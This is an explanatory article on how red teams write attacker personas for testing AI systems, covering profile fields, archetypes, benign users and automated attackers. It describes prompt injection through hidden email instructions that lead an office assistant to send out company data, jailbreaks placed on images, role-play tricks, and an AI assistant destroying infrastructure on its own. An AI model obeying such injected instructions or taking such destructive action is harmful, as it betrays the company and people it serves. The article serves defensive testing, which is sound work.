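# Attacker personas in red-team planning for AI systems

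## Red teaming, threat models and the origin of attacker personas

An attacker persona is a written profile of one kind of person or program that might misuse or attack a system. Red teams, which test a system by acting as its adversaries, write these profiles before testing starts and then approach the system with each persona's aims and limits. Personas began in software design, where designers in the 1980s and 1990s described invented users so that they would stop designing for themselves. Security engineers later used personas to describe the people they wanted to keep out. The use of personas in testing AI systems is recent and is based so far on practitioners' guides and a small number of experiments.

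### What a red team does and decides

The name "red team" comes from Cold War war games. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, a Google paper (Fabian and Crisp, 2023), traces it to the early 1960s, when the Pentagon used simulations from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to evaluate strategic decisions. The red team played the Soviet Union and the blue team played the United States. Computer security teams later adopted the idea. Google's security red team imitates nation states, politically motivated hackers, lone criminals and malicious insiders, copying each actor's motives, goals and preferred tools.

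Red teaming an AI system is often more mundane. A tester types a prompt (the text a user gives to a model) into a chatbot or another product built on a language model, reads the response, changes approach and tries again, recording whatever produces a failure, such as violent content, a leak of private data or dangerous advice. Google's Fabian and Crisp reserve the term "red teaming" for a full simulation, in which the tester plays an attacker who pursues a specific goal in a specific scenario. They call the search for single prompts that give bad results "adversarial testing". Many people use "red teaming" for both. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues compared six publicly reported exercises, including tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and two of Anthropic's Claude models, and found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria for success.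 Attacker personas fit Google's narrower sense best, since a profile of an attacker is of little use to a tester without a scenario.

Before writing any prompts, the team has to specify which version of the model it is testing, which safeguards are already in place and which product the model is part of. Fabian and Crisp point out that an attack that does little harm against a model in isolation can be catastrophic when a product gives that model access to sensitive data.

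The team also has to choose which harms to look for. Some of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied had a specific target, such as risks to national security, but more of them covered "harmful" behaviour in general, in the hope of finding a wider variety of failures.

Red-team planners must also decide whom the team will imitate. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, uses the example of a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope, but if it fears a smooth talker who persuades an employee to open the door, it gives them personnel files. Lockpicks would hinder the team in the second test because an employee who noticed them would grow suspicious. If the bank chooses the wrong test and the vault survives, the bank is left with a false sense of security.

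Time and access limit what red teamers can find. In the cases that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowds of recruited testers had limited time and could reach the model only through its API, while teams of experts had looser limits and sometimes received a version without safeguards. An adversary with a month will find things that a tester misses in an afternoon, so one of the planning questions that Feffer and colleagues propose is whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's.

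### Threat models and attack vectors

A threat model describes who might cause harm through a system, how, and with what result. CSET treats it as the central design choice in a red-teaming exercise, because it determines which tests are in scope and what counts as a harmful output.

In one of CSET's examples, a company uses a language model as an office assistant that can read, write and send email and consult private company data. An outsider who knows something about the assistant sends an email with hidden instructions. The assistant reads the email, follows the instructions and sends company data to the outsider, who may publish it or use it against the company. The outsider is the actor, the hidden instructions are the route, and the loss of the data is the result.

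An attack vector is a route by which an actor could make the system fail, stated as something to test. For the office assistant, one vector is an incoming email that contains instructions, and a tester can record whether the assistant acts on them. If the outsider can also reach the assistant another way, such as through an attached document, the same threat model gives further vectors.

In CSET's other worked example, members of the public with no hostile intent ask a general chatbot for legal advice and are fined after acting on the false information it gives them. They may know nothing about the law or the risks of AI. A test team that imitated only hostile outsiders would have little reason to ask the questions these users ask.

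The description of the actor is the least detailed part of both examples. CSET's entry for the office assistant describes the attackers only as having some knowledge of the system and wanting to manipulate it into sharing private data. That could be a resentful former employee or a professional fraudster. The former employee knows the names of projects and managers and could write a message that looks internal, whereas the fraudster may have more practice but less information, and may move on to another company after a few failures. An attacker persona adds enough detail to this part of the threat model for a tester to tell what the actor would try and when they would give up.

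### Cooper and the elastic user

The word "user" had troubled software designers because it was vague in the same way as "attacker". In *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, first published in 1999, Cooper (2004) complained that programmers designed for an "elastic user" whose abilities they changed to suit the needs of the moment. They assumed a computer-literate expert when it suited them to make people search the Windows file system for their information, and an obliging beginner when a step-by-step wizard was more convenient. Programmers could therefore build whatever they liked and still claim to be serving the user.

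Cooper's remedy was to stop talking about "the user" and design for one persona, a precise description of an invented user and what that user wants to accomplish. One of his examples, Emilee, uses version 5.1 of WordPerfect to write letters to her grandmother, works as a new-accounts clerk for an airline in Memphis, and drives a dark-blue 1991 Toyota with a scrape on the rear bumper. The scrape makes Emilee feel like a real person to the team, though it has no bearing on any software. Feeling real makes her harder to change to suit the design. Once everyone knows what Emilee can do, nobody can quietly turn her into an expert because that would make a feature easier to build.

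Cooper made up his personas' names and personal details, but he said that the personas themselves emerged from investigating the people who would use the product. *Personas and the Role of Design Documentation*, an article in the design magazine Boxes and Arrows, quotes his account of the first one. In 1983 he was writing a project management program and interviewed seven or eight likely customers, including a woman named Kathy, who assigned staff to projects at an advertising agency. While his code compiled, he walked around a golf course and acted out a project manager loosely based on Kathy, asking the program aloud for the functions she would need. The article concludes that the persona was the role-play, and that the document designers now produce is at most a reminder of it. Red teaming is closer to Cooper's role-play than most later design work is, because a tester who adopts a profile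 has to act it out against a system that responds.

The design researcher Don Norman recalled in *Ad-Hoc Personas and Empathetic Focus* (2004) that a group at Apple was already using personas under another name when he arrived in 1993. He credited Cooper with making them popular.

### From users to attackers

Some personas in security work described the users of security software rather than attackers. In *Adapting Personas for Use in Security Visualization Design*, Stoll, McColgin and colleagues profiled the people who would use their software to make sense of large, changing bodies of data. One persona, Frank, was an analyst at a defence contractor who tracked network data in Excel. As in Cooper's method, the persona stood for someone the designers wanted to help.

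Steele and Jia (2008), in *Adversary Centered Design*, applied the persona method to adversaries and proposed "anti-personas" for threat modelling. Atzeni, Cameroni and colleagues (2011), in *Here's Johnny*, found the proposal intriguing but speculative, and knew of no one who had carried it out. They noted that security engineers already had ways to look at a system from the attacker's side, such as attack trees, which are diagrams of the paths an attacker might take to a goal. But the engineers filled in those diagrams without knowing with any certainty who the attackers were. A team that imagines a super-hacker may pay for defences far beyond the risks its system faces.

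Atzeni and colleagues defined attacker personas as behavioural specifications of archetypical attackers of a system. They wrote six for webinos, a European project to run web applications across phones, computers, televisions and cars. The six included Frankie, an unskilled youngster with public hacking tools; Gary, an irrational current or former member of staff whose access nobody had revoked; and Irwin, a professional software developer who steals intellectual property. They based the personas largely on public court records of real offenders. Participants at a project workshop then used the personas while drawing attack trees. One step in a tree was to trick a user into installing an application. When the group considered how Irwin would do this, they discussed the trust between colleagues at work, which is a more testable idea than the step alone.

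One part of Cooper's advice suits attackers less well than users. He accepted a stereotype if it made the persona more believable, and his designers could talk to users anyway. Atzeni and colleagues regarded stereotypes of attackers as the problem to be solved, and noted that data directly from attackers is hard to get. Designers are likely to discover a wrong idea about Emilee when a real clerk uses the program, but a wrong idea about Irwin could go unnoticed for years because real attackers don't want to be studied.

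Software engineers also use the term persona non grata, Latin for an unwelcome person, for a persona of an unwanted user that helps them find threats during design. *Crowd Sourcing the Creation of Persona-Non-Gratae for Requirements-Phase Threat Modeling* (Mead, Shull and colleagues, 2017) places this work at the requirements stage, when a team is still deciding what the software should do. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University's *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (2018) describe a procedure that begins with models of the attackers, then moves on to targets and likely means of attack. More recently, *From Persona Non Grata to Persona Imperitus* (2025) uses the idea in a study of emergency communications software that has to be both secure and easy to use. A good persona leads these engineers to change the design, but a red team usually works on a system that already exists, so its personas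 have to lead to tests.

### Personas in AI red teaming

Language models widened the range of people worth profiling, because anyone who can write a sentence can make a chatbot fail, and some will do so by accident. Luis Ladino's *Attacker Personas*, part of a set of guides and templates he publishes as Adversarial Design Thinking, therefore covers actors from the patient expert to the misinformed user who means no harm, as well as automated systems. Ladino criticizes ordinary red teaming because testers adopt personas only informally, on instructions such as "think like a hacker". His *Attacker Persona Template* is a form that testers complete before testing. It has the actor's name, type and goal at the top and a worksheet on the actor's knowledge, motive and limits below.

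In his *Workshop* for the start of a project, the group maps the system, its users and its known defences before writing the persona. *Exercises*, his list of shorter activities, allows 15 to 20 minutes for each persona.

These templates are one practitioner's published method rather than a standard, and other formats exist. *Adversary Personas* is a card deck for teams of two to ten people, who list what they want to protect, identify their adversaries and then role-play them. Packt's *Personas and Archetypes*, a section of a threat-modelling textbook, starts from a plain list of attacker types. CSET finds few established standards or best practices for AI red teaming as a whole.

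Ladino justifies borrowing personas from human-centred design by saying that the field has validated and rigorous methods for building them. That may be true of personas based on interviews and observation, but it does not follow for a profile that a tester writes in 15 minutes about someone they have never met. *Attacker Personas* supports its case with a worked example and no measurements. Adam Shostack, who wrote a textbook on threat modelling, argues on the Shostack + Friends Blog that most people have no idea how to think like an attacker, because they do not know what matters to one or how one spends the day. His objection applies here too, since a form can remind a tester to ask what the attacker knows, but the tester has to find the answer elsewhere.

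### Three uses of the word "persona"

In the work described so far, a persona is a profile that a human tester adopts. Since 2025, researchers have also given such profiles to language models that write attacks. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) describes software that rewrites test prompts from the standpoint of a particular person, such as a political strategist or a stay-at-home mother. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) combines attacker personas with explicit lists of strategies to broaden the narrow set of tactics that automated attacks tend to use. A later paper, *PersonaTeaming* (2026), adds an interface in which human red-teamers draft the personas and can use the software's rewritten prompts.

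It is usually wrong to apply results from giving personas to models to the practice of giving them to human testers, or the reverse. An experiment in which a model writes more varied attacks after receiving a profile is evidence about that model. Finding out whether the same profile would get a human tester to break a habit requires an experiment with human testers.

"Persona" can also mean a role that the target model plays. Fabian and Crisp give the harmless example of a grammar checker whose developer instructs the model to act as an English professor. Attackers use roles too, when they ask a chatbot to speak as a fictional character in the hope that it will ignore its rules. If a tester imitates an impatient opportunist who tries this trick once and leaves, the opportunist is the attacker persona, and the fictional character is part of the attack.

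## What an attacker profile contains

Security researchers have no standard list of fields for an attacker profile. *An Attacker Modeling Framework for the Assessment of Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Deloglos, Elks and Tantawy, 2020) made this point about attacks on software that controls physical equipment, such as industrial plants. It cites a review by Rocchetto and colleagues that condensed earlier schemes into six profiles built from 29 properties. That is too many for a person typing prompts into a chatbot to keep in mind, though a simulation can handle them.

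Six fields are enough for most tests of AI systems: the actor's archetype, goal, motive, knowledge, capabilities and constraints. Luis Ladino's *Attacker Persona Template* covers the same information but puts knowledge and motive under the headings of the empathy map, a worksheet from user research. An entry is worth including if a tester would act differently without it.

CSET's office assistant, which has access to email and private company data, is a convenient target for trying out the fields. The attacker could be a project manager who has just lost her job at the company and wants something from its files.

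### Archetype

The archetype is the broad type of actor the persona belongs to, defined by its relation to the system (a stranger, a customer, an employee or a program). "Insider who has recently lost her access" is a more useful entry than "hacker", which is vague because it covers both a teenager with borrowed software and an intelligence officer. Changing the archetype changes the tests. The insider would write one careful message for one company, whereas an opportunist would send a well-known trick to fifty companies and see where it worked.

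People often confuse an archetype with a demographic description. The 2026 version of *PersonaTeaming*, software that writes test prompts from a persona's standpoint, instructs a language model to give each persona a name, age, occupation, location, background and behavioural traits. Occupation often matters because it affects what the actor knows and how they write, location matters if it determines their language, and age rarely changes a test.

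*Attacker Lists* (Shostack, 2014) collects several older sets of attackers. One set, published by Robert Barnard in 1988, includes Derek, a 19-year-old addict who steals to pay for drugs, and Abdurrahman, who heads a cell of militants with weapons training and technical support from a small government. Derek's addiction suggests that he needs money soon and will take whatever he can sell, but his age adds little. A security team can infer Abdurrahman's capabilities from his training and support. His name only invites a stereotype, and Atzeni and colleagues wanted attacker personas to replace stereotypes.

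Demographic details change what a language model writes. In the 2025 version of *PersonaTeaming*, the prompts the software rewrote for a stay-at-home mother often contained words such as "homemade", while a rewrite for a political strategist asked for research findings that a campaign could present selectively. The strategist's occupation supplied a skill and a use for the answer. The developers also regarded the mother's prompts as evidence of a distinct perspective, although "homemade" may be only a change of vocabulary. A team can check whether a detail matters by removing it and asking whether the tester would still run the same tests.

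### Goal and motive

A goal is the specific result that the actor wants from the system. "Steal data" is too vague, but "Obtain the draft budget of the project she used to run, before the company publishes it" is specific enough for a tester to tell whether the attack has worked. If the former manager instead wanted to embarrass the company in front of a client, the tester would try to make the assistant send an unapproved email.

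A motive is the reason the actor wants that result, and it also affects how long they keep trying. A profile needs more than "malicious" to explain why the result is worth the trouble, for example "Thinks she took the blame for a failing project, wants to prove it to a journalist, and would spend several evenings on it." A tester playing her would come back the next day with a new approach, while a tester playing a fraudster who planned to sell the same budget to a competitor would give up after a few refusals.

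Carnegie Mellon University's procedure for writing a persona non grata, the software engineers' persona of an unwanted user, has separate questions for motivations and goals. The example is Mike, a contractor who installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for a town and was later turned down for a job there. His motive is bitterness towards the town and his former employer. His goal is to make raw sewage leak into parks and rivers through what look like malfunctions, so that the public turns on both organizations. Bitterness alone would fit many attacks, including some that Mike would want people to know about. His wish to make the leaks look accidental helps explain why he also plans to disable the alarms at the pumping stations, which gives the engineers a reason to check whether anyone could do that unnoticed.

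A one-word motive can mislead planners about an attacker's likely targets. Shostack reprints a set of personas that Dave Aucsmith and two colleagues wrote at Microsoft between 1999 and 2003. One persona, JoLynn Dobney, is a computer technician whose chief motive is personal fame, which would lead a reader to expect well-known targets. Yet she once carried out a persistent attack on her local library over a 25-cent late fine.

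### Knowledge and capabilities

Knowledge is what the actor knows, or wrongly believes, about the system and its safeguards. CSET's "some knowledge of the AI system" is too vague. A tester could do more with an entry stating that the former manager knows the project's code name and who approves its spending, has never seen the assistant's instructions, and believes the assistant trusts any email with a manager's name on it. Without the code name, the tester would have to start with general questions about projects and budgets.

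Details of this kind can decide whether an attack works. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) reports that attempts to extract data from a language model are generally more successful when the attacker starts with more specific and complete information. In one case it cites, researchers supplied one sentence from a New York Times article and got back further fragments of the article.

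The actor's mistaken beliefs belong in the profile too. The former manager may wrongly believe that the assistant trusts a manager's name. A tester who knows that the company checks senders' addresses will be tempted to skip using a manager's name, but the former manager would try it, and the check may fail.

Capabilities are the skills, access, tools and resources that the actor can use. The tester needs specifics, such as "writes convincing business email, can send it to anyone at the company from a private account, cannot log in, has no software for sending variations automatically", because "technically skilled" would leave them guessing. If the company had forgotten to close the manager's account, the tester would type requests straight into the assistant instead of hiding instructions in an email. Vassilev and colleagues list these as different capabilities, using "query access" for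 an attacker who can put requests to the model and "resource control" for one who can alter a document, web page or other material that the model will read.

An attacker's access can matter more than their skill. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team tested a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused to help with illegal activities when the testers asked in text, but it often complied when they placed the instructions on an image. A tester playing an attacker who could only enter text would have missed this weakness.

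Deloglos and colleagues point out that an expert is not necessarily more likely to choose a difficult attack when an easier one may succeed. The capabilities field therefore sets an upper limit on what the tester may try, but it doesn't mean the tester should start with the hardest attack.

The *Attacker Persona Template* mixes knowledge with capabilities, which are easy to confuse. It puts what the attacker knows about the system in the empathy map, but also lists "familiarity with the specific system" under capabilities and "technical knowledge gaps" under constraints. One way to sort the entries is to ask whether a leaked document would change them. By this test, the code name is knowledge, and the manager's years of practice at writing deceptive email are a capability, since no document could supply them.

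An attacker's knowledge can turn into access during an attack, as when someone logs in with a password they have learned. Vassilev and colleagues describe something similar in attacks on models, where an attacker with ordinary access may first use it to learn how the model works inside, and then use that knowledge to mount a stronger attack. A profile describes the attacker at the start, so the tester should also note anything the attacker would learn along the way.

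### Constraints

Constraints are whatever would make the actor stop, slow down or pass over an attack that might work, such as limited time or access, missing skill or fear of detection. "Limited resources" is too general an entry because it is true of nearly everyone. A better entry for the former manager is "works only in the evenings, has signed a severance agreement, and will do nothing the company could trace to her". Without the agreement, she might write under her own name and mention her years at the company, which would make the message more persuasive. Because she has signed it, the tester has to use an anonymous account and give up that advantage.

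An actor may be unable or unwilling to do something. The *Attacker Persona Template* includes a filled-in example of an academic who is testing, for a research paper, whether a model produces stereotypes about demographic groups. The academic has no automation tools and no expertise in jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's restrictions. They also won't use any technique they would be embarrassed to cite in the paper. A team leader can enforce the lack of tools by taking the tools away, but the tester has to remember what the academic would refuse to do, even an hour into the session, when a disreputable technique would be the quickest way to get a result.

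Lack of skill is the constraint most likely to become outdated, because an AI assistant can provide some of the skill an actor lacks.

### Ladino's six archetypes

In *Attacker Personas*, Ladino describes six archetypes and what each should test. The malicious expert is very patient, has deep technical knowledge, and builds an attack over several turns of conversation. A tester in this role tests the strongest safeguards. The opportunistic actor has moderate skill, tries jailbreaks already in circulation, and soon gives up if they fail. A tester playing the opportunist checks whether the developers have fixed the weaknesses they know about.

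The curious amateur has little technical skill and comes across harmful outputs while exploring. Ladino expects this persona to reach odd cases that deliberate attacks would miss. The misinformed user means no harm, but doesn't understand the model's limits and so asks questions that lead to harmful answers. A tester who plays this user examines how people's actual use of the product differs from the use the developers intended.

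An automated attacker sends many variations of a request. Imitating one tests per-user rate limits, the detection of suspicious patterns, and whether safeguards work consistently when the wording changes. An insider has legitimate access and knows what the system is for. A tester in this role looks for people or inputs that the system's designers were wrong to trust.

These archetypes overlap because Ladino sorts actors by several different criteria. "Expert" and "amateur" describe skill, "malicious" and "misinformed" describe intentions, "insider" describes a position, and "automated" means the actor is a program. A resentful database engineer is both a malicious expert and an insider. The former manager fits none of the six exactly, since Ladino's insider still has access. In his filled-in example, Ladino classes the academic as a curious amateur, but a curious amateur finds harmful outputs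 by accident, while the academic looks for them with controlled experiments.

Aucsmith's group at Microsoft sorted attackers by motivation and skill, with four steps on each scale. As Shostack reproduces the scales, the motivations were curiosity, personal fame, personal gain and national interests, and skill ran from the "script kiddie", who can only follow the instructions for other people's tools, to the specialist with advanced training and money. The scales give sixteen possible combinations, and when the group applied them to FBI data on computer attacks, they arrived at eight personas.

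One of the eight is David Bradley, a first-year computer science student who has no idea how his attacks work but has time and persistence. Ladino's opportunist is more skilled than David but gives up sooner. A team that used the opportunist as listed would never play anyone like David, so it is safer to decide on persistence separately for each persona. Neither of the Microsoft scales records whether the attacker is an insider.

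Different archetypes can lead to the same findings. Ladino writes that a team that tests as only one persona finds only one type of vulnerability, but the academic among his six archetypes looks for stereotypes, and Microsoft's red team looked for them with an average user in mind. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the team asked an image generator for scenes with people such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying gender, and labelled the genders by hand in 50 images for each prompt. The testers based the wording on the persona, but an average user wouldn't request the same picture 50 times. They did so because they needed to measure something. The six archetypes are most useful for reminding a team of people it may have forgotten.

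### How other schemas divide the same information

An attacker profile is one of several ways to record who might misuse a system. Microsoft's red team describes a test by the system, the actor, the tactics and techniques, the weakness that makes the attack possible, and the impact. CSET's table of threat models has columns for the AI system, its privileges, the human actors, the vulnerability, the downstream impacts and a potential defence. NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks rather than people, using criteria that include the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its latest edition is from March 2025, although NIST planned to update it every year.

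| Field | *Attacker Persona Template* | Persona non grata, Carnegie Mellon University | Microsoft, Bullwinkel and colleagues | CSET | NIST, Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archetype | Choice of six | Free description of the person | Actor, either adversarial or benign | Human actors | None |
| Goal | Own field | Goals | Appears as the impact | Part of human actors | Availability breakdown, integrity violation, privacy compromise, misuse enablement |
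| Motive | Empathy map | Motivations | None | None | None |
| Knowledge | Empathy map, partly repeated under capabilities | Part of skills | None | Part of human actors | White-box, gray-box or black-box |
| Capabilities | Own field | Skills, including equipment and contacts | Appear as techniques | None for the actor; a column for the AI system's privileges | Query access; control of training data, of resources or of the model |
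| Constraints | Own field | Only the wish to get away with it, under goals | None | None | Implied by missing capabilities or knowledge |
| Link to tests | Attack vectors with reasons and priorities | Misuse cases | Procedure | Vulnerability | Classes of attack |
| Users who mean no harm | Included | Not the purpose | Included | Included | Out of scope |

Only Ladino and Carnegie Mellon include motive. NIST has little need for it because an attacker's motive doesn't affect whether an attack on a model works. But a red team needs it because motive helps determine how many attempts the tester should make before giving up.

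The goals in NIST's taxonomy are much broader than the goal in a profile. An attacker may want to stop other people from using the system (availability breakdown), make it produce results that serve the attacker (integrity violation), obtain restricted information (privacy compromise), or get around the owner's restrictions on its use (misuse enablement). The former manager and the fraudster both fall under privacy compromise, so the category can't replace the entry about the budget. The list is more useful for checking a set of profiles. If all of a team's personas want information, nobody will test whether an attacker could make the assistant unusable for the rest of the company.

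NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge, including the training data and the model's design, a black-box attack assumes little or none, and gray-box attacks lie in between. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to see how a system would fare against the worst possible adversary. Because the scale measures only the amount of knowledge, it does not capture the former manager's false belief about senders' names.

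Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's red team recommend choosing the impact first and then working backwards to the ways an adversary could cause it, while Carnegie Mellon's persona non grata procedure starts with a motive. A team that starts with a motive may produce a vivid character who couldn't do much damage to the system. Starting from the impact avoids that, but the actor can become just a label for an attack the team has already chosen. In two of Microsoft's five published case studies, the whole entry for the actor is "adversarial user". Such a user is as elastic as the one Cooper complained about, because testers can give them whatever skill the attack needs.

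Deloglos and colleagues try to calculate how likely an attacker with a given profile is to choose each possible action. They rate the attacker and each action on the same properties, mostly on scales from 0 to 1, and measure the distance between the two sets of ratings. An action at distance *d* gets the score 1 − *d*/*D*, where *D* is the sum of the distances for all the actions. The probability that the attacker will choose an action is that action's share of the total score. For three actions at distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the probabilities are about 42, 33 and 25 percent.

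With a long list of actions, the formula gives them all nearly the same probability. Suppose one action out of a hundred matches the attacker perfectly and the other 99 are all equally distant. The perfect match then gets a probability of 1.01 percent and each of the others gets 1.00 percent. The framework first discards actions that wouldn't work on the target, but the profile still has little influence unless only a few actions remain. Ladino's form has a simpler device that suits a red team better, a column next to each attack vector where the team writes why this persona would try it.

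### Users who mean no harm

The misinformed user has no hostile goal, so "attacker" is the wrong word. Security specialists disagree about whether to include such people in the exercise. Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures that happen without an adversary, such as inaccurate answers. Some attacker lists have included careless people for years. Intel's list, which Shostack reprints, includes an untrained employee and a reckless employee as well as a disgruntled one. A list from OWASP, an organization for web application security, has an entry for accidents and carelessness.

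Microsoft's red team uses the neutral word "actor" for both scammers and typical chatbot users. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that harmful content is probably worse when it reaches an ordinary user than when the same content reaches a deliberate attacker. A plausible reason is that the ordinary user never wanted the content and may believe it, while the attacker worked to get it and knew what it was.

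All six fields still apply to a person like this. For example, someone might ask a chatbot whether she can ignore a letter from a court. Her goal is to find out what she has to do, and her motive is that she can't afford a lawyer. She believes the chatbot has checked the current law. She can describe her situation clearly but can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A tester who knew these things would ask in everyday language, leave out facts a lawyer would mention, and accept a confident reply without a follow-up question.

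The system has failed when an attacker gets what they want, but the woman with the letter wants a correct answer, and the system has failed if she doesn't get one. The tester therefore can't use her goal as the criterion for failure and has to take it from the threat model, where the team has written down the harm it fears. In this respect she is closer to Cooper's Emilee, whose goals the designers wanted to serve, than to the former manager.

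Attack vocabulary can distort tests in which the persona isn't an attacker. Microsoft's testers played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who intended self-harm, to see how a chatbot would respond. In their write-up, Bullwinkel and colleagues list "Defense Evasion", a standard category for attackers who slip past safeguards, as one of the tactics. A grieving person isn't trying to evade safeguards, so a tester who thinks of the session as evasion may push harder, or more cleverly, than that person would.

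The 2026 version of *PersonaTeaming* has separate instructions for generating personas of red-teamers and of regular, everyday users. The instruction for users rules out experts, hackers, specialists and professionals. Teams that write profiles by hand could also label everyday people "users" and report their results separately. An attack success rate that includes the woman with the letter is misleading, because she wasn't attacking the system.

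An attacker profile isn't useful for threats that have no attacker. OWASP's list also includes floods, fires, lightning and meteors, for which every field would be empty. CSET mentions a less obvious case, in which an AI office assistant destroys digital infrastructure on its own while the people around it mean no harm. The team can't test for that with an attacker persona, but it can write a profile of the employee who gives the assistant an ordinary task and have a tester play that role.

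### Scripts and AI agents

Lists of attackers included software long before language models. OWASP's begins with viruses and worms, which have no particular target. Ladino describes an automated attacker as having "No creativity, infinite patience". This fits a script, which works through a fixed list or varies its requests by rule. It no longer fits every automated attacker, because a language model can now read the reply to one attempt and write a different one.

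Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much this matters. They wrote 21 scenarios in which one model does a job, such as sorting support tickets without revealing a code, and another model tries to make it break a rule. The attacker has up to 15 rounds. After each round it sees the defender's reply and whether the attempt succeeded, while the defender remembers nothing from earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for a total of 945 contests. Attackers succeeded in the first round in 0 to 1 percent of contests, depending on the defender. By the fifteenth round, they had succeeded in 7.9 percent of the contests against Opus, 9.5 percent against GPT-5.4 and 16.8 percent against Gemini.

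An attacker with 15 attempts would do better than an attacker with one even without learning anything, so the researchers also used three of the scenarios to compare attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies with attackers that couldn't. Both had 15 attempts, but those with the history won 13 of 36 contests and those without it won none of 36. A script is in much the same position as the attackers without the history. The comparison is small, and a real attacker may get less feedback than these models did. For example, someone who plants instructions in an email to the office assistant may never see what it did with them. Even so, the difference is a good reason to treat scripts and AI agents as separate archetypes.

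They also call for different tests. A limit on the number of requests, or a filter for near-identical messages, may stop a script. An AI agent might need only 15 attempts, each worded differently, so the tester has to check whether any part of the system links them. In another comparison by Jain and colleagues, attackers succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the defending model started afresh each round, and in 17 of 54 when it kept the earlier exchanges. This is a reason to test the same agent both within one long conversation and across many new ones.

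Some fields need to be read differently when the attacker is an AI agent. Its motive is usually that of the person who runs it, and its persistence depends on how many attempts that person is willing to pay for. The capabilities entry should name the model. Against each defender, the three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one did alone, although they also had three times as many contests. One constraint is that the model, unlike a script, may refuse to write certain attacks. Jain and colleagues say that tests with AI attackers complement human red teaming because people can pursue strategies that the models decline to use.

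### Organized groups

One profile can describe a group if the group acts like a single attacker. Barnard's Abdurrahman leads a cell, and his capabilities can include the cell's training and government support. A profile based on Carnegie Mellon University's questions can also include helpers, since a persona's skills may include relationships with people who have skills the persona lacks.

A single profile doesn't work for a group whose members know different things or face different limits. Suppose the former manager has a friend who still works at the company, and a fraudster offers to pay them both. OWASP's list warns that criminals often get help from insiders. The friend can log in but is afraid of losing his job. The manager knows the code name but has signed the severance agreement. The fraudster has years of practice at deceptive email but has never heard of the project. If the team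 merges the three into one persona, it gets a nonexistent expert who has a login, knows the code name and has nothing to fear.

Three short profiles, with a note of what each person could pass on, are more realistic. The friend might look up who now approves budgets, since that search would attract no attention, but he wouldn't copy the budget itself. A tester playing the fraudster would then have only the approver's name and the code name from inside the company.

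Outside support raises a similar problem. Shostack warns that teams easily fall into arguments about what an archetype can do, such as whether their terrorist has a state sponsor and access to government laboratories. The team can settle that argument by writing one profile with laboratory access and one without, and deciding which of them it can imitate.

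## Why testers repeat their own style of attack

Filling in six fields for every actor takes time, and the effort pays off only if testers would otherwise miss something. Ladino argues in *Attacker Personas* that they would. His argument rests on four premises:

1. Without structure, testers draw on their own experience.
2. Attacks that come from similar experience resemble one another and miss some of a system's failures.
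3. Other people will meet those failures when they use the system.
4. A written profile leads testers to attacks they would not otherwise try.

A tester's default attack style is the set of attacks they try when given no structure. Ladino expects a security researcher to default to technical exploits and a content moderator to content policy violations. He thinks neither would naturally test what happens when a naive user wanders into a harmful subject. He offers no data for this, but psychologists have studied similar repetition since the 1940s, and researchers have more recently looked for it in AI red teams.

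### Fixation in the laboratory

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people measured out water using three jars of known size. In one problem the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target was 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off enough to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After several problems that could be solved by the same method, Luchins gave people problems that also had a shortcut. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, the method still works, but filling the 23-unit jar and pouring off 3 is quicker. About four in five of the people who had practised the method kept using it, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of those who had skipped the practice problems.

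One later problem had jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. The recipe gives 42, and only the shortcut (28 − 3) works. Nearly two thirds of the practised group failed to solve it, compared with about one in twenty of the others. Luchins also had some participants write "Don't be blind" on their papers before they reached the shortcut problems. This weakened the effect but did not remove it.

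Luchins's participants picked up their habit within minutes, so his experiments are better evidence that people repeat what has just worked than that they fall back on their professional background. A red-team manager can offset the effect of professional background by choosing testers with different backgrounds, but any of them can still get stuck on the first attack that succeeds.

David Jansson and Steven Smith found a related effect among engineers and named it design fixation in a 1991 paper. They asked engineering students to design objects such as a bicycle rack for a car or a measuring cup for blind people. Only some of the students first saw a sketch of a flawed example. The two groups produced about the same number of designs, but the students who had seen the sketch copied more of its features, including its flaws. The instructions for a spill-proof coffee cup ruled out straws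 and mouthpieces, but the example had both, and students who had seen it tended to include them anyway. Jansson and Smith found fixation among professional engineers too.

Red-team instructions often include sample attacks, and a filled-in persona is also an example. Design fixation suggests that testers may copy such examples more closely than the writer intended, even when told to be creative.

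### How background and instructions shape attacks

In the best-known early collection of attacks on language models, testers repeated themselves, but not necessarily because of their backgrounds. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers on models built by Anthropic. The workers received a short list of sample topics and otherwise had to think up their own attacks. Some wrote a fill-in-the-blank request for insults and changed only the blanks. About 50 workers produced some 80 percent of the attacks, so the habits of a few people strongly influenced the collection.

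Most of the workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so those who found a quick formula earned more per hour. Feffer and colleagues similarly noted in their 2024 review that testers who were short of time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. A persona would not remove either incentive. Ganguli and colleagues collected the demographic survey anonymously, so they could not check whether workers with different backgrounds attacked differently.

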